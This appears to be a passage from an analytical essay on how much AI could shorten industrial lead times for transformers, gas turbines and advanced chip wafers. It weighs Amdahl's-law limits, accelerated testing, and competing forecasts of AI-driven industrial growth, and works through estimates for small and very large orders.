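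The programme also drew on existing resources. The United States had the world's largest steel industry, many engineering works that could switch to ship engines, and workers and factories left idle by the Depression. A shipyard needs land, cranes and welders, but few specialised machines that have long order queues of their own. An expansion of advanced chip production might have the land, but it would have none of the other advantages.

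The same government backed Ford's Willow Run factory in Michigan, which had a harder product to make. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 to build the B-24 bomber, which another company had already designed. It completed its first aircraft there about a year and a half later, in the autumn of 1942, and took more than another year to reach its goal of about one bomber an hour, in 1944. Ford had to make thousands of special tools for an aircraft with far more parts than a car, the army kept changing the design, and workers were hard to find and house.

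In peacetime, Tesla built a much more complicated plant slightly faster than CG Power built the one in Sehore. It broke ground in Shanghai in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. The city supported the project, the factory made a car that Tesla already built in California, and at first it imported many of the parts.

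## What faster thinking can shorten

Tesla's Shanghai plant opened quickly partly because the car and the process for making it already existed. An AI that designs and plans very quickly would give a buyer some of the same advantage for a product nobody has made before. The time saved depends on how much of the lead time is design and planning, and on what other work is happening at the same time.

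### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits the gain. The same argument applies to a lead time:

T = T_fixed + T_thinking ÷ s

T is the lead time. T_thinking is the time on the critical path spent waiting for somebody to calculate, decide or negotiate. T_fixed is the rest of the critical path, including winding, drying, transport and the order queue. s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes future AI systems that take in information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

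The table applies the formula to the 300 MVA transformer and the hypothetical transformer factory from the earlier sections. It counts as thinking all 42 days of transformer design and all six months the factory's owner spends on the site and drawings.

| Case | Lead time now (months) | s = 2 | s = 10 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all parts in stock | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
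| Transformer, bushings ordered on the first day and five months away | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Transformer, one-year order queue | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| New transformer factory | 40 | 37 | 34.6 | 34 |

In the first row, a tenfold speedup brings delivery forward by 38 days, and a hundredfold speedup saves less than four days more. Faster design doesn't help in the second row, because the finished coils would only wait longer for the bushings. It doesn't help in the third row either, because the engineers can draw while the order is in the queue.

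The formula treats each step as either all thinking or none, but design work also includes waiting for the customer to approve drawings. If approval takes ten days, the transformer in the first row needs at least 111 days however fast the engineers think, compared with 101 with immediate approval. Steps counted as fixed can also include some thinking, such as the hours in the test bay when engineers discuss an odd reading.

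### AI in design, scheduling and process control

Factories and their customers spend time thinking or coordinating when they prepare bids, design products, schedule work, look for faults, choose process settings and negotiate with suppliers. There is little independent evidence that AI has shortened any of this work in a working factory, and many of the figures come from companies that sell or use the software.

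The broadest data come from the US Census Bureau, which asked manufacturers about their use of technologies such as machine learning in 2017 and 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adopting AI lowered productivity at first. Surviving factories that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster later on. Adopters also held more unfinished goods. By Little's law, a factory with more unfinished goods and no more output has a longer cycle time, so AI probably lengthened cycle times in these factories in the short run. The data predate the AI systems of the last few years, which may be easier to introduce.

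Scheduling software can save a lot of planning time without saving much production time. The trained scheduler for building modules planned an order of 80 modules in 13 seconds, but its schedules took only a little less production time than those from a simple rule. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on computer-generated orders.

BMW reported in 2023 that software that monitors the conveyors at its Regensburg plant for early signs of faults avoided about 500 minutes of stoppages a year, or a little over eight hours on a line that runs for thousands of hours a year.

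Finding the cause of a delay can be harder than predicting a breakdown, because the relevant data may not have been recorded. INFICON's analysis of chip-factory data used about 2,200 weekly observations, and its model still lacked important influences on cycle time. The company suggests recording transport time directly and tracking how full the batch machines run. A faster analyst with the same records would lack the same data, but might notice sooner which sensor to install.

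Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its cuLitho software could prepare a chip mask overnight, a job that used to take two weeks of computing, and TSMC later began using it in production. Most of the speedup came from running the calculation on graphics processors. It helps customers ordering a new chip but not those reordering an old one, who already have the masks.

*Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) studied how engineers choose settings for an etching machine. Engineers and algorithms each tried to etch a hole of a given shape in a simulated process, with a charge for each trial wafer. The best engineer reached the target at a simulated cost of $105,000, and the algorithms usually did worse on their own. When the engineer ran the first trials and an algorithm finished the job, the cost fell by about half. The contest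 was run by Lam Research, which makes etching machines. A real machine would drift and break down in ways that the simulation may not capture.

How long a negotiation takes also depends on how quickly the other side replies. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), a chatbot in a Walmart pilot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers it approached, but the negotiations took 11 days on average. The software could answer within seconds, so most of that time was probably spent waiting for the suppliers. Two AI systems could settle the terms in minutes if both companies let them sign.

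### Better knowledge of the process

Engineers can also shorten a physical step by finding that part of it is unnecessary, or that a different method works. Chip makers, for example, used to test whether damp air corrodes a packaged chip by keeping it at 85 °C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. In 1986 Stewart Peck combined published results from many such tests into a formula for how time to failure depends on temperature and humidity. Industry standards now also accept 96 hours at 130 °C and the same humidity. The corrosion still takes time, but engineers know how much faster it happens in the hotter chamber.

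The Delft experiments could shorten a transformer's standing time in a similar way, if makers trust the results enough to reduce the margin.

Amodei argues that good researchers often miss such discoveries for years. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but needed another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Manufacturing may have similar missed opportunities, though nobody knows how many.

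Engineers still have to test a new method. Suppose a foundry wants to dry its ceramic shells faster. In each trial, making and inspecting a blade takes 20 days, and the engineers need another ten to study the result and choose the next recipe. Ten trials in a row take 300 days, and a final 1,000-hour strength test adds 42 days.

- With instant thinking between trials, the total falls from 342 days to 242.
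- If better choices also halve the number of trials, it falls to 142.
- If the foundry runs the original ten trials in two rounds of five, still with instant thinking, it needs only 82.

The last option uses more furnaces and moulds at once, and it works only if the engineers can choose five useful recipes before seeing results from any of them. Choosing the recipes well saves more time here than choosing them quickly. But even with a perfect first guess, the foundry would need 62 days for one trial and the test.

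### Endurance tests and first articles

A maker has to show that a new product will last, and in some cases the only direct way is to run it for a long time. Chip companies typically qualify a new process by operating 77 chips from each of three batches for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more, with no failures allowed. They don't repeat the test for each order, so it delays the first customers of a new process but not buyers of established chips.

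The main concern for turbine blades is creep. Engineers hang a weight on a heated sample and measure how fast it stretches and when it breaks. A blade may have to last 25,000 hours, almost three years. Turbine makers also test whole machines. Mitsubishi runs new models at its own power station in Japan for about 8,000 hours, or 11 months, before offering them for general sale.

First-article approval is quicker, though it can also hold up a delivery. In aerospace, an inspector measures a part from the first production run against every requirement on the drawing. The manufacturer has to repeat this after a significant change to the process or a move to another factory. Car makers commonly want at least 300 parts from one continuous run, to check that the process is stable. The inspection may take only days, but if the part fails, the factory has to make another. For a turbine blade this means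 another 9 to 22 days by the earlier estimate, and longer if the moulds need changing.

These tests protect buyers who want to use the product for decades. A buyer who needs a turbine for only two years could accept a shorter test. She could also install the turbine at once and keep testing samples of its alloy under slightly harsher conditions, so that the samples age faster than the blades. If a sample cracks early, she has some warning. Makers already do something similar when they inspect the machines with the most running hours to learn what to expect in the others.

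### Accelerated testing

In an accelerated test, engineers use heat, voltage or load to make a product age faster, then calculate how long it would last in normal use. For failures that come from a chemical reaction or the movement of atoms, they usually use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = e^((E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test))

The temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a particular kind of failure responds to heat. The table is for a chip that normally runs at 55 °C.

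| Activation energy | Acceleration at 125 °C | Normal use that 1,000 hours represent | Hours at 150 °C for the same ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6 times | 9 months | 600 |
| 0.5 eV | 22 times | 2.6 years | 420 |
| 0.7 eV | 78 times | 8.9 years | 300 |

Engineers often assume an activation energy, E, of 0.7 eV when they don't know the value. If a chip fails through a mechanism with an E of 0.3 eV, a test that seems to cover nine years of use covers only nine months. To measure E, they have to run chips at several temperatures until some fail, which takes longest at the lowest temperature.

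Testing more chips for less time works for some kinds of failure. If chips fail at random, testing 2,310 chips for 100 hours provides as much information as testing 231 for 1,000 hours. But if chips fail because they wear out, none of the 2,310 will have aged enough in 100 hours to show it.

Metallurgists have a similar formula for creep, the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to rupture in hours. At a given stress, P is roughly constant for an alloy, so a sample that would last 25,000 hours at 900 °C should break after about 2,500 hours at 950 °C and 300 hours at 1,000 °C. Testing at 1,000 °C would cut a test of nearly three years to less than two weeks.

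However, the metal may behave differently at the higher temperature. In a nickel alloy, the tiny particles that make it strong grow and begin to dissolve, so a very hot test partly measures a weaker material than the one in service. With some chromium steels for power-station pipes, the steel in service became weaker than the steel tested. Over tens of thousands of hours, a new kind of particle formed and used up the fine ones that gave the steel its strength. Shorter tests at higher stress ended before this happened, and standards bodies later had to lower the allowed stresses. European guidance on creep data limits extrapolation to three times the longest test, so a claim about 100,000 hours needs a test of almost four years.

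A hot test can also make a chip look better than it is, because in many older transistors high-energy electrons damage the insulating layer more when the chip is cold.

An AI with a good model of the material might predict such changes, and could choose the tests that best distinguish between two explanations. It would still need a slow test to check a slow mechanism that nobody has seen before, unless the early stages are already visible under a microscope.

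### The argument for fast industrial growth

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to speed up industry in stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which the two think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Much later, very small machines that build things atom by atom could double far faster.

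Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates the doubling time from government data, assuming that robots and AI can do all human work. Today a new factory is useful only if there are workers for it. If robots can staff it, the main limit on growth is how quickly factories and machines can produce more factories and machines.

Suppose an economy has a single product, machines, and $100 worth of them can make $79 worth of new ones in a year, after paying for materials and replacing what wears out. If nobody consumes anything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in ten and a half months. Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries at once, looking for the mix that grows fastest. He also gets 0.79 for plants that run day and night, as in wartime, including the cost of the robots and computers. Growth is slower if people consume part of the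 output. In his later AI Frontiers essay, the economy doubles every 20 months with about half reinvested.

Binder includes the lag between paying for capital and using it. Money goes into a building gradually, so he takes the average lag as about half the construction time. The table converts some of his growth rates into doubling times.

| Average lag for equipment | No lag for buildings | Buildings 6 months | Buildings 1 year | Buildings 2 years |
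|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 5 weeks | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 14 months | 15 months | 18 months |

Even two-year lags for buildings, which would mean about four years of construction, do not raise the doubling time much beyond a year and a half. Binder argues that a growing economy can have many projects under way at once, so a new one finishes every day even though each takes as long as before.

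He also answers the objection that some work will be hard to automate. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short, because everyone who did the other 19 tasks can move to that one. This depends on how quickly they can learn the remaining task. GE Vernova hired workers about a year before it needed them, and a new blade inspector or coil winder would probably not be much quicker to train.

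### The argument for slow industrial growth

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. They argue that, even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, the progress would matter only once companies had turned the methods into products and changed how they work.

The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came after they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which they learned to do by trying it in one industry after another.

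Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so an AI has to learn it separately in each place. Rapidus's experience fits this argument, because it had IBM's transistor design and still sent engineers to Albany to learn the process. Trials can expand only slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of driving and improvement, while a program learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

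Against the historical comparison, AI Frontiers argues that an AI that can do any job would be more like a newly arrived skilled worker than a new kind of machine, so companies would not have to reorganise around it. Binder accepts that slow adoption could delay the growth by some years, but not that it could prevent it. He adds that if one country forbids automated factories, another will build them and grow richer.

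The disagreement is partly about who adopts the technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, presents resilience to misuse and slow effects on jobs as separate arguments, and only the one about jobs depends on slow adoption. An AI that ran its own factories would not have to persuade thousands of managers to change their habits. At least at first, it would still need qualified parts from companies with such managers.

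Amodei takes a position between the two. He lists what can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complicated to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Experiments often have to run one after another, so a project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing an experiment that replaces a slower one. A commenter on GreaterWrong's copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought Amodei was still too cautious, since nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

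This criticism is partly right about lead times. Foundries already have a faster way to make moulds, and builders found a faster way to cool a dam. But the commenter does not say when an AI would find other faster methods, and each would need its own trials.

### Testing the arguments against real lead times

Binder's final estimate assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. One month is too short for the products in the earlier sections. A large transformer takes about five months to make and a large turbine perhaps a year, so by his rule that the lag is half the process time, their lags are two and a half to six months. The average chip factory took 22 months from the start of construction to production, so its lag would be 11 months. Raising the lags to six months for equipment and a year for buildings only lengthens the doubling time in the table from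 13 months to 15.

It is possible to try even longer lags with a one-product version of the calculation:

g × e^(g × lag) = g₀

Here g₀ is the growth rate without a lag and g is the growth rate with one. The factor e^(g × lag) appears because the economy has to pay today for machines that will be ready only when it is larger and needs more of them. With g₀ = 0.79 and a uniform lag of half a year, g is 0.59, close to Binder's 0.58. With an average lag of four years, far longer than any project in the earlier sections, g is 0.27 and the economy doubles every 2.6 years. Long lead times alone would not keep a fully automated economy from growing much faster than today's.

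The order queue is a more serious problem for the first few years. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, every industry is already the right size, so there is no shortage of turbines or transformers. Machinery makes up 17% of that economy's output, compared with 1.1% in the United States now. The real economy would first have to expand its machinery makers greatly, and their order books are already full. Binder models this transition separately. AI Frontiers puts the first doubling of total output at several years, and that of electricity generation at about four.

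Doubling US electricity generation in four years looks optimistic. The United States generates about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 490 GW. Doubling that with new gas power stations running 85% of the time would take about 577 GW of them, or 144 GW a year. Siemens Energy expects the whole world to install 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year. Existing power stations could run for more hours and solar farms could supply part of the rest, so the target isn't impossible. But it would require far more equipment than today's factories make, starting in the first year, before new factories were finished.

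The transition model divides the economy into only 71 industries. If turbines, printing presses and machine tools share one industry, the model can treat spare capacity for one as capacity for another. Readers of the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar doubt about advanced chips, whose production is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can make up for them by being larger. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

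Robots have a hidden bottleneck of this kind in reducers, the precise gearboxes in their joints that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and that a humanoid robot uses six, so current production is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could raise reducer production 10 to 30 times by 2030. Three years after such a surge, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible, and more than 15 million only if things go unusually well. The AI Frontiers forecast is tens of millions of robots within a few years. The two forecasts may not be far apart, since Denain and Rivière assume human managers and the AI Frontiers figure includes other kinds of robot.

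Industries have sometimes grown as fast as Binder's economy would. Denain and Rivière calculate that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold before it, and output of tanks grew 4.5-fold, compared with 2.6-fold. American synthetic rubber output grew even faster from almost nothing, though the industry took four years to build. But tank factories took workers, steel and machine tools from carmakers, and if every industry doubles at once, none can give up these resources to the others.

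An automated economy could run its factories day and night, which accounts for part of Binder's speedup. Coil winding would gain, since a single shift leaves the lathes idle for most of the day, but chip factories and heat-treatment furnaces already run around the clock. Busier machines also have longer queues, so some of the extra output would come with longer cycle times.

Binder's calculations give a maximum, but they don't show how close a real economy would get to it. A forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analyses showed that such growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Judging the likelihood would also require knowing whether companies will invest before they are sure of demand, which GE Vernova was reluctant to do.

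## A worked estimate for a small order and a very large one

A buyer cannot work out from economy-wide growth rates when her own equipment will arrive. Suppose she wants one 300 MVA transformer, 1 GW of gas turbines and 10,000 wafers made on TSMC's 3nm process, and then 100 times as much of each. The turbines are a standard model, and the chip's masks already exist because she has ordered it before. The lead times end when the goods leave the factory, so they exclude time on site, which may be another 18 months for a heavy-duty turbine.

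### Splitting the quoted lead times

A generator step-up unit is a transformer that feeds a power station's output into the grid. The average lead time for one was 144 weeks, or 33 months, in a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, as reported by Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives 80 to 210 weeks for large units.

For the turbines, GE Vernova's order book at the end of September 2026 implied a wait of 4.8 years, or 57 months. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) gives lead times of three years or more for Siemens Energy, while Wood Mackenzie mentions six years.

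TSMC publishes no lead time for wafers. TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* relays a supply-chain report that those fabs had no room left in 2026, and Sohail (2025), in *TSMC two 2nm plants sold out for 2026*, reports the same for 2nm. On those reports, a new customer who asked at the end of 2025 would have waited about 16 months: 12 for a start and about four in the fab, if 3nm takes roughly the 120 days that Rapidus gives for 2nm. If the following year were sold out too, the wait would be about 28 months. A customer with capacity already booked waits only the four months in the fab. These sources are weak. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) attributes a higher profit margin partly to fuller fabs, which is consistent with the reports but does not show how long customers wait.

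The table does the subtraction in months.

| Item | Quoted lead time | Process time | In-factory waiting | Extra wait for parts | Order queue (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33 (18–48) | 4.7 | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 1.3 (bushings) | 27 (12–42) |
| 1 GW of turbines | 57 (36–72) | 12 (6–18), with waiting and parts | – | – | 45 (18–66) |
| 10,000 wafers | 16 (4–28) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) | 2.7 | 0 | 12 (0–24) |

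The queue makes up between three-quarters and four-fifths of each central estimate. For wafers this share is an assumption, because the quoted figure was built up from the queue. For the transformer, the 27 months are the time a buyer would save by going first. The actual queue is probably two or three months longer, because it overlaps with the design work and the wait for bushings.

Older lead times give a rough check. Large transformers took 12 to 14 months before the pandemic, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin, so about 20 of the 33 months are new, and customers would already have been queuing for about seven months. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* reports that Wood Mackenzie's average for gas turbines rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. That is about three years of new waiting, compared with the 45-month queue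 in the table. The three large makers together had about 220 GW on their books in mid-2026, according to Jaffe (2026). At the 65 GW a year used below, that is 41 months of work, so GE Vernova's queue is longer than average.

### Three buyers

The ordinary buyer joins the back of each queue. The second buyer is first in every queue, including those at parts suppliers and at each machine. The third is also first in every queue and needs no time for planning or design.

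None of them gets more than a quarter of the output she can reach, which is about the share Siemens Energy allows all its data-centre customers together. For the two who go first, the lead time is the build time of one unit plus N ÷ (s × R), the time needed to start N units at a share s of yearly output R. For the ordinary buyer it is the quoted lead time plus the same term. The yearly outputs are:

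- **Turbines:** Wood Mackenzie puts world capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, so a quarter is about 16 GW. The 115 GW in the earlier table was a forecast. Argus Media gives 30 GW for the three largest makers in 2024, which must be too low now if GE Vernova alone is reaching 20.
- **Wafers:** TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a newspaper report of 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. A quarter of that is 45,000 a month.
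- **Transformers:** about 400 plants worldwide can make 4,700 GVA (4.7 million MVA) a year, according to figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy in Power Peak Digest. The average plant could therefore make about 39 units of 300 MVA. But China has around 60% of the capacity, as Zheng (2026), in *Role as transformer producer enhanced*, reports from the IEA, and a buyer has to approve each factory first. Assume she has approved ten. A quarter of their output is 98 transformers a year.

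The 10,000 wafers make 400 lots, too many for staff to carry by hand. With a quarter of the lots hot and machines 85% busy, the hot-lot formula gives a wait of about 42 minutes for each hour of processing. At that rate, the wafers need 50 to 75 days in the fab, plus a week to start them all.

The next table gives the time until the last unit leaves the factory, in months.

| Order | Ordinary buyer | First in every queue | First, with instant planning and design |
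|---|---|---|---|
| 1 transformer | 33 (18–48) | 6.0 (4.7 if bushings are in stock) | 6.0 (3.3 if bushings are in stock) |
| 1 GW of turbines | 57 (36–72) | 13 (7–19) | 13 (7–19) |
| 10,000 wafers | 16 (4–28) | 2.3 (1.9–2.7) | 2.3 (1.9–2.7) |
| 100 transformers | 45 (21–73) | 18 (9–31) | 18 (9–31) |
| 100 GW of turbines | 131 (105–152) | 86 (75–98) | 86 (75–98) |
| 100 GW, with 20 GW a year of new capacity | – | 67 (56–67) | 64 |
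| 1,000,000 wafers | 38 (20–53) | 24 (18–28) | 24 (18–28) |

For the small order, going first cuts the wait for the last item from almost five years to about one. If the buyer needs everything together, the delivery date depends on the turbines, which arrive last. The transformer has seven months to spare, and the buyer needn't pay for hot lots, because ordinary lots take four months once the fab has started them. A buyer without priority can get smaller turbines in 18 to 36 months, according to an Electric Power Research Institute manager whom The Vanguard USA cites.

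Instant planning saves almost no time here, because the turbines and the chip are repeat orders and the transformer still can't be finished until its bushings arrive.

For an order of 100 GW of turbines, going to the front of the queue saves the same 45 months, but the total wait would otherwise be 131 months. The buyer still waits more than seven years, six of them because 100 GW takes that long to build at a quarter of the world's output, or 16 GW a year.

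She can add to that by paying for new factories. In the second-to-last row, I assume that 20 GW a year of new capacity, all for her, opens after 40 months, like the hypothetical transformer factory. Until then she takes her quarter of existing output. The last turbine arrives a year and a half earlier as a result. Instant planning would take six months off the 40 and bring the last turbine forward by another three months. If the new capacity opened after 20 months, as GE Vernova's did, the total would be 56 months.

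Both opening dates are optimistic for an expansion of this size. Arab News' *Middle East gas-fired capacity poised to reach 530 GW by 2035* reports that S&P Global expects all turbine makers' current plans together to add about as much, roughly 30%, by 2030. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive says the constraint is now the physical capacity of the supply chains rather than capital.

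### The order size at which the limit changes

For a small order, the build time of one unit is longer than the time it takes to start the whole order. The two are equal when

N = P × s × R

where P is the build time. Above that size, yearly output is the main limit. A second threshold comes from replacing P with the expansion time. Below it, the existing factories have started the whole order before a new one could open, so new capacity doesn't help.

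| Product | Output becomes the main limit | New capacity starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MVA transformers | 49 units | 110 to 330 units |
| Gas turbines | 16 GW | 27 to 54 GW |
| 3nm wafers | 92,000 | 1.0 to 1.4 million |

The last column uses expansion times of 14 to 40 months for transformers, 20 to 40 for turbines and 22 to 32 for chips. Output becomes a constraint for wafers at nine times the list, for turbines at 16 times and for transformers at 49 times.

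At 100 times the small list, the buyer is past the first threshold for all three products, but clearly past the second only for turbines. A million wafers is right at the second threshold. The existing fabs need 22 months to start them, as long as the average chip factory once took from the start of construction to production, and a new fab then has to increase its output gradually. According to the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research, TSMC plans to install machines in its next 3nm phase from early 2027, start production in late spring at the earliest and take up to a year more to reach 25,000 wafers a month. A buyer in a hurry for a million wafers does better to bid for a larger share of the existing fabs' capacity.

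She could also switch to 2nm, but her chip would need a new design, and the queue for machines is no shorter. TrendForce expects TSMC's 2nm output to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and SemiWiki mentions estimates of up to 140,000. With a quarter of that output, she would need 29 to 40 months to get a million wafers.

The transformer industry is already adding more capacity than the buyer needs. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts nearly 200 GVA of new capacity in 2026, and her 100 units total 30 GVA.

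### Varying the least certain inputs

The one-year build time for a turbine is a guess, and the quarter share is based on one company's policy. The table varies one of these assumptions at a time, with times in months.

| Assumption | 1 GW | 100 GW | Output becomes the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time 12 months, share 25% | 13 | 86 | 16 GW |
| Build time 6 months | 7 | 80 | 8 GW |
| Build time 18 months | 19 | 92 | 24 GW |
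| Share 5% | 16 | 381 | 3 GW |
| Share 100% | 12 | 30 | 65 GW |

In every row, build time is the main limit on the 1 GW order and output is the main limit on the 100 GW order. The delivery time for the large order, however, ranges from two and a half years to almost 32. Nearly all of that range comes from the buyer's share of output, which depends on what sellers and governments will allow. Build time greatly affects when the small order arrives but hardly affects the large one.

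The result for wafers is also stable, since starting a million would take more than five months even with TSMC's entire 3nm output. The result for transformers is not stable. Starting the 100 transformers takes about six months, the same as the build time, if the buyer gets half of the ten factories' output or has approved 20 factories instead of ten. With a quarter of all the capacity outside China, it would take less than a month, although that capacity includes plants too small for a 300 MVA unit. Whether 100 transformers is a large order depends mostly on how many factories the buyer has already approved.

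### Mistakes that change the answer

The five months for bushings overlap with the wait in the transformer maker's queue, so adding them to the 33-month quote to get 38 would count the same delay twice. The 57 months for turbines already include the year of building, because GE Vernova's 122 GW includes the machines on its factory floor, so adding another year to get 69 months would also be double counting.

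A buyer at the front of the queue can get 1 GW of large turbines in about 13 months. The 57-month lead time, which would put a new customer's delivery in mid-2031, is therefore mostly queueing and not a physical minimum. An order for 100 GW would take about six years longer than 13 months, even at the front of the queue.

World totals can also make lead times look too short. A quarter of the annual world total of 4,700 GVA would cover the 100 transformers in nine days, but ten approved factories would need a year. Similarly, using the 35 to 53 days for a single hand-carried lot of advanced wafers would underestimate the time for 400 lots by three to four weeks.
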